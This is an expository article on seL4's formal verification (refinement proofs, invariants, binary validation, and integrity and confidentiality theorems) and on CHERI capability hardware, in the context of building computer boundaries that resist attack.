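# Formally Verified Kernels and Capability Hardware as Defensible Boundaries: seL4, CHERI and Arm Morello

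## The case for provable boundaries inside computers

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. In 2009 its developers in Sydney completed a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code behaves as its design says it should, and they have since added proofs that it keeps programs apart. CHERI is an extension to processors, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, that builds unforgeable access rights into the hardware. Morello is the chip designer Arm's prototype of a CHERI processor. Both projects try to put a boundary inside a computer that a hostile program cannot cross, whatever it does.

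*Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, makes a general argument for such boundaries. Duettmann runs the institute, Peterson co-founded it, and Miller is a computer scientist who has long worked on access control. The book argues that all security starts with defensible boundaries. A strong enough force can break any physical wall, but repeated attempts don't wear down the mechanism that keeps two programs in separate regions of memory. An attacker can get past it only if it has a flaw. The book considers perfect boundaries of this sort inexpensive and says ordinary processors already come with them. It makes a slightly weaker claim for modern cryptography, which it considers close enough to perfect.

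They also think perfection matters more for software than for walls. A burglar has to put at least some attention into each house, but malware spreads using its victims' own machines, so each extra victim takes its author almost no effort. Walls only make attacks harder, and a software defense that does the same therefore gives much less protection. Automated tools can already find and exploit flaws, so a shortage of skilled human attackers no longer offers much protection. Duettmann and her co-authors connect this to AI by arguing that a world safe from dangerous AI would first have to be safe from cyberwar.

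They qualify the word "perfect" by noting that people can build a perfect system without ever being certain they have done so, because the proof or the program that checked it may contain a mistake, or everyone may have misunderstood what it proved. The contrast itself is also problematic, because the software boundary runs on chips and memory, which are physical objects and so subject to the rule about walls and stronger forces.

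### Holes in the boundary

The book argues that most software is insecure, even if good boundaries are easy to build, because programs have to cooperate. A program behind a boundary with no openings would be safe but useless. Modern software consists of parts that strangers wrote, and those parts have to request things from each other, so programmers make holes in the boundaries. Mainstream systems make these holes too large, like someone who gives a courier a house key to fetch a parcel instead of handing over the parcel.

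Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* holds that access control must spread the rights that cooperation needs while limiting the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities, so blocking all access is not a solution.

There are two main ways to grant access. Reiher's textbook chapter *Access Control* compares them to guarding a nightclub with a bouncer who has a list of members, or with a lock to which every member has a key. An access control list is like the bouncer's list. Each file carries a list of the users who may read or write it. When a program asks to open the file, the operating system identifies the user it is running for, looks for that user on the list, and checks that the entry allows the requested access. Unix compressed this list into nine bits per file (read, write and execute, for the owner, for one group and for everybody else), and most systems in the Unix tradition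 still use that scheme.

This check does not depend on which program makes the request. Suppose Alice runs a program that sorts the lines of a file. It runs with all her permissions, so it can open that file, but it can also delete her photographs and read her mail. If the program has an exploitable bug or a malicious author, the operating system will permit this damage while applying its rules correctly.

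Now suppose the sorting routine starts with access to nothing, and Alice gives it a capability to one file. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and gives the program holding it specific rights to that resource. The routine can read and rewrite the file, but it can't touch the photographs because it holds no capability for them. A bug in the routine can now ruin only that one file, which is roughly the risk Alice meant to take.

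Under the principle of least authority, also called least privilege, a program should have only the rights it needs for its current task. This is hard to achieve on ordinary systems. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) gives the example of a user who downloads an untrusted program and wants it to process one file and access no others. Linux offers no clean way to do this. Containers and similar mechanisms exist for the purpose, but Heiser, who leads seL4's research group, regards them as hacks.

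### Are the two schemes really different?

Many computer scientists have thought of access control lists and capabilities as the same information in two formats. That information can be drawn as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Access control lists store the table by column and capabilities store it by row, so the choice between them seems to make no difference.

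Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that because the table is a snapshot, it leaves out what matters, which is how rights are transferred and how programs refer to resources. Under access control lists, a program refers to a file by a name that anyone can write, and the right to use the file is recorded elsewhere. A capability combines the reference and the right, so a program cannot even refer to a resource it has no right to use.

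Suppose a compiler has permission to update a billing file and also lets each user name a file for its output. If a user without permission to write to the billing file names it as the output file, the operating system lets the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler has permission. This is called a confused deputy. In a capability system, the user would have to supply a token for the billing file, and doesn't have one. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, argues that every system based on access control lists is vulnerable to this kind of attack, including all the mainstream ones.

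Access control lists and capability systems also differ in granularity. Whoever maintains an access control list must know the names of the parties on it, which is unworkable for programs that start and stop all day, so in practice the lists name user accounts. Capability systems can give each running program, or each component of one, its own rights.

Access control lists have some advantages over capabilities. Reiher points out that a file's list shows who can reach it, whereas in a pure capability system one would have to search the capabilities held by every program. Duettmann and colleagues add that access by identity works better after something has gone wrong, because it identifies someone to hold responsible, though they favor capabilities for preventing the damage.

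Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be contained and revoked, despite critics' worries that holders would pass tokens on uncontrollably and that nobody could ever take one back. A program can send a token only to a program it can already reach, so two groups of programs with no connection between them can never become connected. Alice can give Bob a token for a go-between that forwards his requests to the real resource, and switch the go-between off when she wants to end his access. seL4 makes this simpler, because its kernel lets the owner of a capability revoke it directly.

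In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann date most of the necessary techniques to the 1960s and 1970s. They blame the delay in adopting them on the trillions of dollars' worth of software already built on other foundations. They hope to displace that software by growing secure systems inside it.

### What does the checking

Tokens are only as reliable as the mechanism that checks them. Applications run in the processor's user mode and can reach the hardware only as the operating system permits. The kernel runs in kernel mode with direct access to everything, so a single bug in it can compromise the whole system.

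Linux runs around 20 million lines of code in privileged mode, and Heiser estimates that they contain tens of thousands of bugs. A microkernel keeps the privileged part as small as possible to shrink the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. seL4 has about 10,000 lines and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs in user mode. Heiser cites a 2018 study, to which he contributed, which concluded that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of known critical Linux compromises and made another 55% less than critical. These figures come from people with an interest in promoting a microkernel. Heiser also notes that small kernels are not necessarily secure, since commercial microkernel systems such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities.

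A kernel separates programs mainly by giving each one an address space, the set of memory addresses that the program can use. The kernel writes tables that map those addresses to physical memory, and the memory management unit (MMU), a part of the processor, applies the tables every time the program accesses memory. The kernel doesn't check each access itself because, as Reiher explains, doing so in software would make the machine ridiculously slow. Even this most ordinary boundary therefore depends on both the kernel filling in the tables correctly and the hardware applying them correctly.

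### Two different things with one name

seL4 and CHERI both use the word "capability", for different things.

An seL4 capability is stored in kernel memory and refers to a kernel object, such as a page of memory or a channel for sending messages. To use one, a program calls the kernel, which checks that the capability authorizes the operation. These capabilities govern everything a program can do outside its address space, but seL4 enforces no boundaries within that space. If a program contains both careful code and a buggy image decoder, each can access all of the program's memory.

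A CHERI capability takes the place of a pointer, the memory address by which a program finds its own data. On a 64-bit machine it occupies 128 bits, which hold the address, the bounds of the region it covers and the permitted uses, plus a one-bit validity tag that the hardware stores separately (Watson, Moore and colleagues, *An Introduction to CHERI*, 2019). The processor checks a capability on every read, write and instruction fetch, without involving the kernel. If a program tries to forge a capability by writing ordinary data over an existing one, the hardware clears the tag, and the processor will not use the result as a capability.

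The two mechanisms work at different scales. In the CHERI design, the MMU still separates address spaces, and capabilities protect pointers inside each one. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2016) presented this division in *CHERI*, at a workshop on microkernels. The two can be combined. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI-seL4 and CHERI-Microkit released* announces an experimental version of seL4 with CHERI support, which the seL4 Foundation has not endorsed.

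seL4 and CHERI are also at different stages of adoption. Heiser reports that seL4 is used in defense systems and mass-produced electric cars. CHERI is less widespread than Duettmann and colleagues make it sound when they write that it is shipping in recent Arm chips. Morello is a prototype, and LWN, a Linux news site, reports that its use is still in research, while newer CHERI designs have settled on a smaller and more commercial set of features.

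### Testing and proof

seL4 differs from earlier microkernels in having a proof, and a small example from *seL4* (Klein et al., 2010) shows what a proof adds to testing. One line of code divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger, computing x/y if x is less than y and y/x otherwise. Tests with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16 both pass, and together they cover every line and branch. But the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0.

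They don't mention another bug. On a machine with 32-bit integers, when x = −2,147,483,648 and y = −1, the answer is one larger than the largest integer the machine can store. Testing every input would catch all of these bugs, but there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, and at a billion tests a second that would take nearly 600 years.

A proof shows that code meets its specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system is meant to do, for every possible input. Anyone trying to prove the one-line program safe would have to show that the divisor is never zero, and would find the bug when they couldn't. For a kernel, such proofs run to hundreds of thousands of lines, far too many for people to check reliably, so seL4's developers used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof. Rocq and Lean are other proof assistants. Isabelle/HOL is itself a large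 program that might have bugs, but only a small core has to be correct for its checking to be sound.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects, meaning cases where the code departs from its specification, in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts the machine. They still run hundreds of tests on each change, partly to check whether the specification describes what people wanted, which no proof can establish.

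seL4's strongest proofs reach down to the instruction set architecture (ISA), which defines for programmers what each processor instruction does. They don't show that a given chip conforms to that definition. The ISA also doesn't describe how long instructions take, so a program might still learn secrets by timing instructions. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if the hardware is faulty or if someone can make it misbehave.

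Klein and colleagues said from the start that the proof removes thousands of lines of C from consideration, so an attacker should target its assumptions instead. The seL4 Foundation lists those assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. Heiser (2025) raised the larger doubt in the title of his keynote, *Will we ever have truly secure operating systems?*, and the limits he listed included an abstract model of the MMU and no proof yet for multicore processors. Duettmann and colleagues want boundaries that would hold against a superintelligence, which is a much harder test than any human attacker has set. It is unclear how much of the perfection they claim would survive on a real machine against an attacker that capable.

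## How seL4's code is proved to match its specification

seL4 sets up address spaces, shares the processor among threads (a thread is one running sequence of instructions), carries messages between programs, and notifies programs of interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need attention. It has only six system calls, the requests a program can make of the kernel, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. One gives up the processor. The other five send or receive messages, and a program can use them only with a capability. To reach another program, it uses a capability to an endpoint, a kernel object that works like a mailbox slot. To ask the kernel itself for something, such as stopping a thread, it sends a message in the same way, using a capability to that thread.

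seL4 hands free memory to ordinary programs as "untyped" regions, and a program that wants a new thread has to supply the memory for it by converting part of a region. Most kernels instead meet such requests from a private pool of memory. Because seL4 has no such pool, programs can run out of memory but the kernel can't. The developers also don't have to prove that any policy for sharing out memory is sensible, because another program sets that policy.

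When a network card raises an interrupt, the kernel only notifies the card's driver, which is an ordinary program, and the driver handles the interrupt. The only driver inside the kernel is for the timer it uses to schedule thread switches. When a program accesses an address with no memory mapped to it, the kernel sends a message to another program, which handles the fault.

### Four descriptions of one kernel

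The proof connects four descriptions of seL4, each more detailed than the last. The most general is the abstract specification, which defines the effect of every system call using sets, trees and functions, without giving algorithms. Its scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, takes only a few lines in the 2010 paper *seL4*. It picks either any thread that is ready to run or the idle thread, which does nothing.

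The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. At this level, the scheduler keeps a queue of threads for each priority and searches them from the highest priority down. The developers wrote this specification in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate it into Isabelle/HOL automatically. They could also run it on simulated hardware with real programs, so the kernel's designers and the people writing its proofs could discuss the same text.

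They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because Haskell needs a runtime system much bigger than seL4. To prove properties of the C code, they used a mathematical model of C that treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes. The model also includes a condition that must hold before each risky operation. For example, a pointer must be nonzero and correctly aligned before the code follows it. The programmers also avoided some features of C that are awkward to model, including goto statements and pointers to local variables.

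The fourth description is the binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs. The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, and a later project used different tools to cover the binary.

### What refinement means

Each of these links is a refinement, meaning the more general version allows everything the more detailed version can do, and possibly more. A scheduler that always picks the highest-priority ready thread refines one that may pick any ready thread, but the second does not refine the first.

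Checking this for whole runs of a kernel would be hopeless, since a run can go on forever. The developers instead used forward simulation, which deals with one operation at a time. Let *s* be a state of the detailed system and σ a state of the abstract one. Let C(*s*) be the set of states that an operation of the detailed system can lead to from *s*, and A(σ) the set that the matching abstract operation can lead to from σ. These are sets because an operation may have several permitted outcomes. The developers choose a relation R that pairs each detailed state with the abstract states it represents, and then prove for every operation that

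if (*s*, σ) ∈ R and *s′* ∈ C(*s*), then there is a σ′ ∈ A(σ) such that (*s′*, σ′) ∈ R.

If the two systems match before a step, then whatever the detailed system does, the abstract system could have done something that leaves them matching. For example, when the C scheduler picks thread 7, the abstract scheduler could have picked thread 7 too. So if the systems match at the start, they match after any number of steps. R, the relation that defines matching, has to stay the same throughout, and anything that programs can observe has to be equal in both systems. Otherwise the developers could make the proof easy by choosing a relation that hides the differences.

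The seL4 proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

This model includes the operations of ordinary programs as well as those of the kernel. Between system calls, programs in the model can change any memory they have access to in any way. The theorem covers every sequence of instructions and system calls a program could produce, so nobody had to list the attacks a hostile program might try.

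### Why invariants take most of the work

The simulation condition is usually false if *s* can be any state. For example, seL4 keeps many of its records in doubly linked lists, in which each entry points to the next and previous entries. Code that removes an entry works properly only if those pointers agree. So the developers need invariants, facts that hold every time the kernel starts or finishes an operation. They can add an invariant to the "if" part of the condition, but then they have to show that it still holds after the operation.

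That second obligation takes the most work. Any code that writes to memory could break an invariant about one list, so the verifiers must check the invariant against the whole kernel, not just the functions that handle the list. seL4 has about 80 invariants, and they depend on each other. In the proof linking the two specifications, establishing the invariants took 80% of the effort and matching the operations took 20%.

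Some of these invariants are simple, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Others support optimizations. Before reusing a block of memory, the kernel must check that nothing still refers to it. The invariants guarantee that any reference would leave a trace in one particular place, so the kernel can compare a couple of pointers instead of searching the whole system. If those invariants were false, this shortcut would let two programs use the same memory for different purposes.

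The developers designed the kernel to keep such proofs manageable. It runs with interrupts switched off, except at a few points where it checks for waiting ones, so no other code can run while a list is half updated. Most system calls have a checking phase, which changes nothing, followed by an execution phase, which can't fail. This makes it easy to prove that the checking phase preserves the invariants, and the execution phase never has to undo partly finished work. Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) built proof rules that let several people work on different functions largely independently, and tried them on 100,000 lines of proof about the executable model.

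### A worked example: copying a capability

A program often copies a capability before giving the copy to another program. seL4 stores capabilities in arrays of slots, so a program might copy the capability in slot S to slot D.

In the checking phase, the kernel finds both slots, makes sure that the program has the authority to use them, and confirms that D is empty and that this sort of capability can be copied. It then carries out the copy. A file of the abstract specification, General Dynamics C4 Systems' *CSpace* (2014), named here for the defense contractor in its copyright notice, defines this operation. Leaving out some bookkeeping for special cases, it has three steps:

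1. Read slot D and assert that it is empty. The proof has to show that this assertion can never fail.
2. Put the new capability in D.
3. Record D's parent in a tree that tracks which capabilities came from which. The parent is S if S holds the original capability to the object, and otherwise it is S's own parent.

When the holder of an original capability revokes the copies, the kernel deletes everything below the original in this tree.

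The C code represents the tree as a list of slots linked by "previous" and "next" pointers, with a few flags to show where the levels of the tree begin. If slot N comes after S in the list, the code has to insert D between them. It writes the capability into D, sets D's previous pointer to S and its next pointer to N, then changes S's next pointer to D, and finally changes N's previous pointer to D.

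Two relations connect these versions. The first relates the abstract specification's tree to the executable specification's list. The second relates each slot in the executable specification to its counterpart in the C code. The packed bits of the C capability must decode to the matching capability in the executable specification, and the slot's two pointers and flags must be the same in both. General Dynamics C4 Systems' *CSpace_C* (2014), a file from the C part of the proof, states the theorem for this operation. If the states match beforehand, and invariants such as the correctness of the list hold, the states also match after both versions insert the capability.

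If the programmer forgets the last update, N's previous pointer still leads to S. The program can still use the capability in D, and a test that makes a copy and tries it out will pass. But the proof fails, because the relation requires N's previous pointer to be D in both versions, and in the C version it is S. To complete the proof, someone would have to show that S and D are the same slot, which is false.

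The mistake would matter later, when someone deletes the capability in N. The kernel removes N from the list by joining the slot before it to the slot after it. Because of the stale pointer, the kernel takes S to be the slot before N and joins S to whatever follows N, which cuts D out of the list. If the holder of S then revokes all the copies, the kernel walks along the list from S and never reaches D. The other program keeps an access right that the holder of S believes is gone. A test would find this only if it made the copy, deleted a neighbor, revoked, and then tried the copy, in that order.

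Linking the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed design errors, such as missing checks on input from programs. The proof of the C code exposed another 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use or automated code analysis. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

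### From C code to machine code

A proof about C code assumes that the compiler translates it correctly, but compilers have many bugs. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, cite a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. One remedy is to use a compiler that has itself been proved correct. The researchers tried the best-known one, CompCert, but its proof uses a different proof assistant and a different mathematical model of C from seL4's proof. The two models might disagree exactly where kernel programmers depart from the rules of the language.

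In 2013, researchers compiled seL4 with gcc, an ordinary compiler, and checked the output using translation validation. This method proves that a particular compilation was correct, without having to prove that the compiler always is. The check covered about 9,500 lines of C and the 11,736 machine instructions gcc produced from them.

For example, one small function in their paper takes two whole numbers, i and j, and returns (i + j)/2. gcc turns it into three instructions, which add the numbers, shift the result right by one bit, and return. Researchers at Cambridge developed a detailed model of what each Arm instruction does, written in another proof assistant, HOL4, and tested the model extensively against real chips. A tool called a decompiler uses the model to derive a mathematical function describing what the three instructions do together, and proves that the description is correct.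 This function adds two 32-bit numbers and shifts the sum right by one bit.

Other tools convert both the C function and this extracted function into the same simple language of steps and branches. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, then search for inputs on which the two versions give different results. If a solver proves that there are none, the versions agree on every possible pair of numbers. The tool uses induction for loops, since a loop may run any number of times.

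This takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base, because the comparison fails if gcc mistranslates something. The developers' model of C also doesn't have to agree with the official C standard, as long as the binary's behavior matches the model.

In exchange, one has to trust the model of the processor and the checking tools. Trusting Isabelle/HOL means trusting little more than its small core, and anyone who doubts the core could write a separate checker in a few hundred lines. The core checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The solvers are bigger and have no such core, and one of the conversions in the 2013 work had not been proved correct. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an attempt to address these weaknesses by repeating the result with more dependable tools. Still, a compiler bug would get through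 only if the checking tools were also wrong about the same code, which seems much less likely than a compiler bug alone.

The check worked for every previously verified function when gcc optimized the code moderately, but only for most of them at the higher setting that seL4 normally used. Staying at the moderate setting made system calls 15–20% slower. The check also applies only to some processors. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists it for one 32-bit Arm version of the kernel but not for the version for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, although Heiser (2021) announced it for that design in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. On 64-bit Arm and Intel processors, users still have to trust the compiler. Even where the tools exist, users avoid trusting the compiler only if they run the tools on their own build, according to seL4's file of known caveats.

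### What the proof excludes and what it doesn't

Functional correctness rules out whole families of bugs, because the specification never allows their effects, or because the model of C requires a proof that they can't happen. *seL4* and seL4's *What the Proof Implies* list the main ones:

- Buffer overflows, where code writes past the end of an array. Attackers have long used these to get their own instructions into a system.
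- Following a null pointer, or using a pointer to the wrong type of data.
- Memory leaks, and freeing memory that is still in use.
- Division by zero, arithmetic overflow, and anything else whose result the C standard leaves undefined.
- System calls that never finish.
- Crashes caused by malformed or malicious requests from programs.

These guarantees cover only the kernel, so a driver running on top of it can still overflow its own buffers or hang. The guarantees also depend on the assembly and startup code, which the proof assumes to be correct.

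The larger gap is that this kind of proof compares two descriptions, and both can be wrong in the same way. In the averaging function, for example, if i and j are both 2,147,483,648, their sum is too big for 32 bits and wraps around to zero, so the function returns zero. The machine code matches the C code, so the check passes even though the correct average is 2,147,483,648.

The abstract specification can also be wrong. If it let a program copy a capability and give the copy more rights than the original, C code that did so would be functionally correct. seL4's explanation of the proofs warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The 300 changes to the abstract specification suggest that this is a practical worry, since many of them were corrections even though experts had written it with care.

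A specification can also be too loose. The abstract scheduler in the 2010 paper is always allowed to choose the idle thread, so a kernel that never ran any program would satisfy that part of the specification. The real kernel doesn't behave like this, because it also refines the executable specification, which fixes the priorities. But anyone who needs an urgent thread to run first has to rely on that more detailed specification, which is harder to read and so harder to check against what people want.

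No proof can fully settle whether a specification describes the right system, but Klein and colleagues point out that one can prove further theorems about it that are closer to what people care about. The developers proved integrity (a program can't change what it has no right to change) and confidentiality (it can't learn what it has no right to learn). The specification with the overgenerous copies would fail integrity. Because of refinement, many such results also hold for the code, without anyone having to reason about C again.

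### What it cost

In 2009 the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C it covered.

The proof took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell version and the abstract specification, took about two and a half more. The developers estimated that they could do a similar kernel again for eight person-years, about twice a standard formula's estimate for building seL4 without a proof. A team without their experience would probably have needed longer.

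Changing the kernel requires more proof work, and the amount is hard to predict from the size of the change. Optimizing a single function needed little new proof. Adding a faster way for programs to reply to each other's messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants about how the kernel used capabilities, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. They included the security theorems and a proof that the fast path, a hand-tuned shortcut for the most common kinds of message, always gives the same result as the ordinary route.

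### What the proofs cover now

seL4 is verified only in particular configurations, each a version of the kernel built for a certain processor with certain features switched on. It ran on about 30 hardware platforms in 2025, and *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) presented a project to extend the proofs to more of them. The table combines seL4's list of configurations with two results that Proofcraft (2026) announced later. People from the original project founded Proofcraft in 2021, and the company now does much of the proof work.

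| Version of the kernel | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, able to host other operating systems | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021, not on seL4's list |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
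| 64-bit Intel | Yes, without the fast path | No | No |

MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which programs of very different importance share a processor. In a car, one chip might run both the brakes and the music player, and the music player must not use up time that the brakes need. The MCS version of seL4 therefore lets a program use processor time only if it holds a capability for it, much as the kernel does with memory. This changed so much of the kernel that the proof took years. On June 29, 2026, Proofcraft, which calls MCS the largest new feature in seL4, announced that it had proved functional correctness for this version on RISC-V. Until then, anyone who wanted seL4's best support for real-time work had to do without the kernel's central proof. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

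Multicore processors are a harder problem. All the proofs assume that only one core is running the kernel, but nearly all modern chips have several cores that run code at the same time. This assumption allows each system call to be treated as a single uninterrupted step. If a second core could change a list while the first was updating it, the simulation argument would have to cover every way their operations could interleave. seL4 does have a multicore version, and a researcher argued formally in 2013 that large parts of the proof carry over to an experimental one, but the version in use remains unverified.

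seL4's unverified code has had the sort of bug that the proof rules out in the verified code. In July 2024 the developers fixed a null pointer error in a multicore configuration that let some programs crash the whole kernel, according to seL4's change log. The same people wrote both kinds of code to much the same standard. The verified code's better record is therefore decent evidence that the proof has prevented bugs that skill and testing alone did not.

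Proofcraft is now working on a way around the problem, and Klein presented the approach in April 2026. It runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, in a fixed arrangement, so programs can use several cores while each copy of the kernel still does one thing at a time. Much of the existing proof should then apply to each copy, but Proofcraft still has to show that the copies can't interfere with each other.

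## What seL4's isolation theorems say

A functionally correct kernel can still run a system with no isolation. seL4's specification lets a program with the right capabilities map another program's memory or stop its threads. Whether two programs are isolated therefore depends on which capabilities each program in the system holds, and functional correctness does not restrict that.

The specification's access rules also contained mistakes that the functional correctness proof couldn't reveal. Klein, Murray and colleagues report in *Provable Security* that the seL4 team found two security holes when reviewing the specification for access control. A program with a read-only capability to a thread could turn that capability into a read-write one, and another nominally read-only capability allowed a change of state. The designers had planned systems that used these rights, then found better designs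 and stopped paying attention to the old ones. They removed the rights altogether, and adapting the proof took less than a person-week.

The isolation theorems are about the specification, and refinement carries them down to the C code. A small example shows what they rule out. Suppose a device runs three components on seL4:

- A network driver, which is large and which strangers wrote. Assume that an attacker has taken it over completely.
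- A key store, which holds the device's secret keys.
- A logger, which records events from the other two.

The driver and the key store each have their own page of memory for log entries. Each alerts the logger to a new entry through its own notification, a kernel object that carries only a signal. The logger can read both pages but can't write to either.

### From capabilities to a policy graph

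A running seL4 system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities. In 2011, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, made this manageable by giving every object in the system a label and describing access between labels only. The result is a policy, a graph whose points are labels and whose arrows are kinds of authority. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, recommends drawing a box around each thread and its private resources, and giving anything shared a box of its own. For the example, the arrows are:

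| From | Authority | To |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Read, Write | Driver's log page |
| Driver | Notify | Driver's notification |
| Key store | Read, Write | Key store's log page |
| Key store | Notify | Key store's notification |
| Logger | Read | Both log pages |
| Logger | Receive | Both notifications |

The full graph also gives each component every authority over itself, and includes a minor authority to reset notifications. It has no arrows for Control or Grant between different components. Control is the authority to determine completely what another component does, for example by writing to its threads' registers. Grant allows a program to send capabilities with its messages.

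Formally, a policy *p* is a set of triples (A, *a*, B), each meaning that component A may use authority *a* on B. Let auth(*s*) be the set of authorities that individual objects hold over each other in state *s*, and let ℓ(*x*) be the label of object *x*. The state fits the policy if

{(ℓ(*x*), *a*, ℓ(*y*)) : (*x*, *a*, *y*) ∈ auth(*s*)} ⊆ *p*.

Every authority that exists in the real system has a matching arrow in the graph. The graph may also allow authority that the system doesn't use.

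Working out auth(*s*) takes more than counting the capabilities in each program's slots. A page table that maps a page as writable also gives write access. So does a message that a thread has started to send, because the kernel checks the capability when the send starts and, for speed, doesn't check it again when the message goes through.

Some graphs are useless as limits. If the driver had Control over the key store, for instance, it could make the key store do anything. The theorems therefore require the policy to be well formed for the subject, which is the component that is currently running:

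- The subject has no Control over any other component.
- The subject has every authority over itself.
- If one component can send capabilities through an endpoint and another can receive from it, each has Control over the other. Given the first condition, this means that the subject can't exchange capabilities with anyone outside its own label.
- If an interrupt can send a signal somewhere, the subject may send a signal there too.

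The last condition is a simplification. An interrupt can arrive at any moment, and the proof treats the resulting signal as coming from whichever program is running. If the network card in the example could interrupt the driver, the policy would therefore have to let the key store signal the driver, and information could flow from the key store to the driver. So the driver gets no interrupts and checks the card at regular intervals.

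### Integrity and authority confinement

Write fits(*p*, *s*) if state *s* fits policy *p* and *p* is well formed for the subject, and write *s* → *s′* if a kernel call by the subject can take the system from *s* to *s′*. Leaving out some general invariants that always hold when the kernel starts an operation, the two theorems are:

**Integrity:** fits(*p*, *s*) and *s* → *s′* imply integrity(*p*, *s*, *s′*).

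**Authority confinement:** fits(*p*, *s*) and *s* → *s′* imply fits(*p*, *s′*).

The condition integrity(*p*, *s*, *s′*) means that everything in the system either belongs to the subject, is the same in both states, or has changed in one of a few ways that the policy allows. For example, a page may change if the subject has Write authority over it. If a thread is waiting for a message on an endpoint the subject can send to, the kernel may change that thread only by putting the message into its registers and buffer and setting it running.

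By the second theorem, the system still fits the policy after each kernel call, so the first theorem applies to the next call with the same limits. Integrity is also transitive, so if the changes from *s*₀ to *s*₁ and from *s*₁ to *s*₂ are both allowed, the combined change from *s*₀ to *s*₂ is too. Between kernel calls, the driver can write only to pages that its page tables map as writable, and those mappings are part of auth(*s*).

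Integrity means that an attacker who controls the driver can't overwrite a key, change the key store's code, stop its threads, or alter its log entries, whatever system calls the driver makes. The attacker can still write false entries in the driver's own log page and erase old ones that the logger hasn't copied yet.

Authority confinement rules out slower attacks, in which the driver first collects access rights and then uses them. Suppose the attacker also takes over the logger, which can read the key store's log page. The logger still can't pass its read access to the driver, because no arrow in the graph allows either of them to send capabilities.

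The policy in this example is well formed for all three components, so nothing needs to change when the kernel switches between them. Brecknell calls such systems static. A static system that fits its policy at the start will always fit it.

Many real systems need a component that can restart or reconfigure others, which requires Control over them. Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different secrecy levels. At each switch, a manager destroys the old router, which is an entire Linux system, and starts a new one. The integrity theorem doesn't apply while the manager is running, so someone has to prove separately that the manager's code behaves well and leaves behind a state that fits a well-formed policy. This extra work can be worthwhile, since Klein and colleagues report that such a device needs fewer than 1,500 lines of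 trusted code besides the kernel, while its untrusted code can be a million lines or more.

Proving both theorems took 10 person-months and revealed no behavior in seL4 that violated integrity. Klein and colleagues estimate that without the functional correctness proof to build on, the work would have taken at least as long as that proof did.

### Availability

Availability means that one program can't stop another from using its resources. For memory, this follows from integrity, as explained in a post published by RISC-V International. The driver can't unmap the key store's pages or delete its objects, because either would be an unauthorized change. It also can't exhaust a shared pool of kernel memory, since seL4 has none.

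Integrity does not guarantee a component processor time. If the driver had a higher priority than the key store and ran in an endless loop, the key store might never run. Whoever configures the system has to prevent this, for instance by reserving time for each component. The key store also has to wait while the kernel serves the driver, so the length of kernel calls matters. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports proven upper limits on how long kernel operations take, but these are for the ARM11, an old 32-bit processor.

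These guarantees also depend on parts of the kernel that the proofs assume to be correct, such as its handling of the processor's caches. In July 2026 the developers fixed a bug in the cache handling that could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). The kernel didn't check whether a page was still mapped before carrying out a program's request to clean up the cache for it. A crash stops every component at once, and this one could happen on the seL4 version with the most complete set of proofs.

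### Confidentiality

Integrity already limits which pages the driver can read, since page tables and capabilities have to fit the policy. But a program can learn secrets without reading the memory that holds them. If a system call's success depended on one bit of a key, the driver could learn that bit by making the call.

The confidentiality theorem compares two runs of the whole system. Suppose the key store holds a different key in each run and everything else starts out the same. If the driver gets the same results in both runs whatever it tries, it can't learn anything about the key. Computer scientists call this property noninterference.

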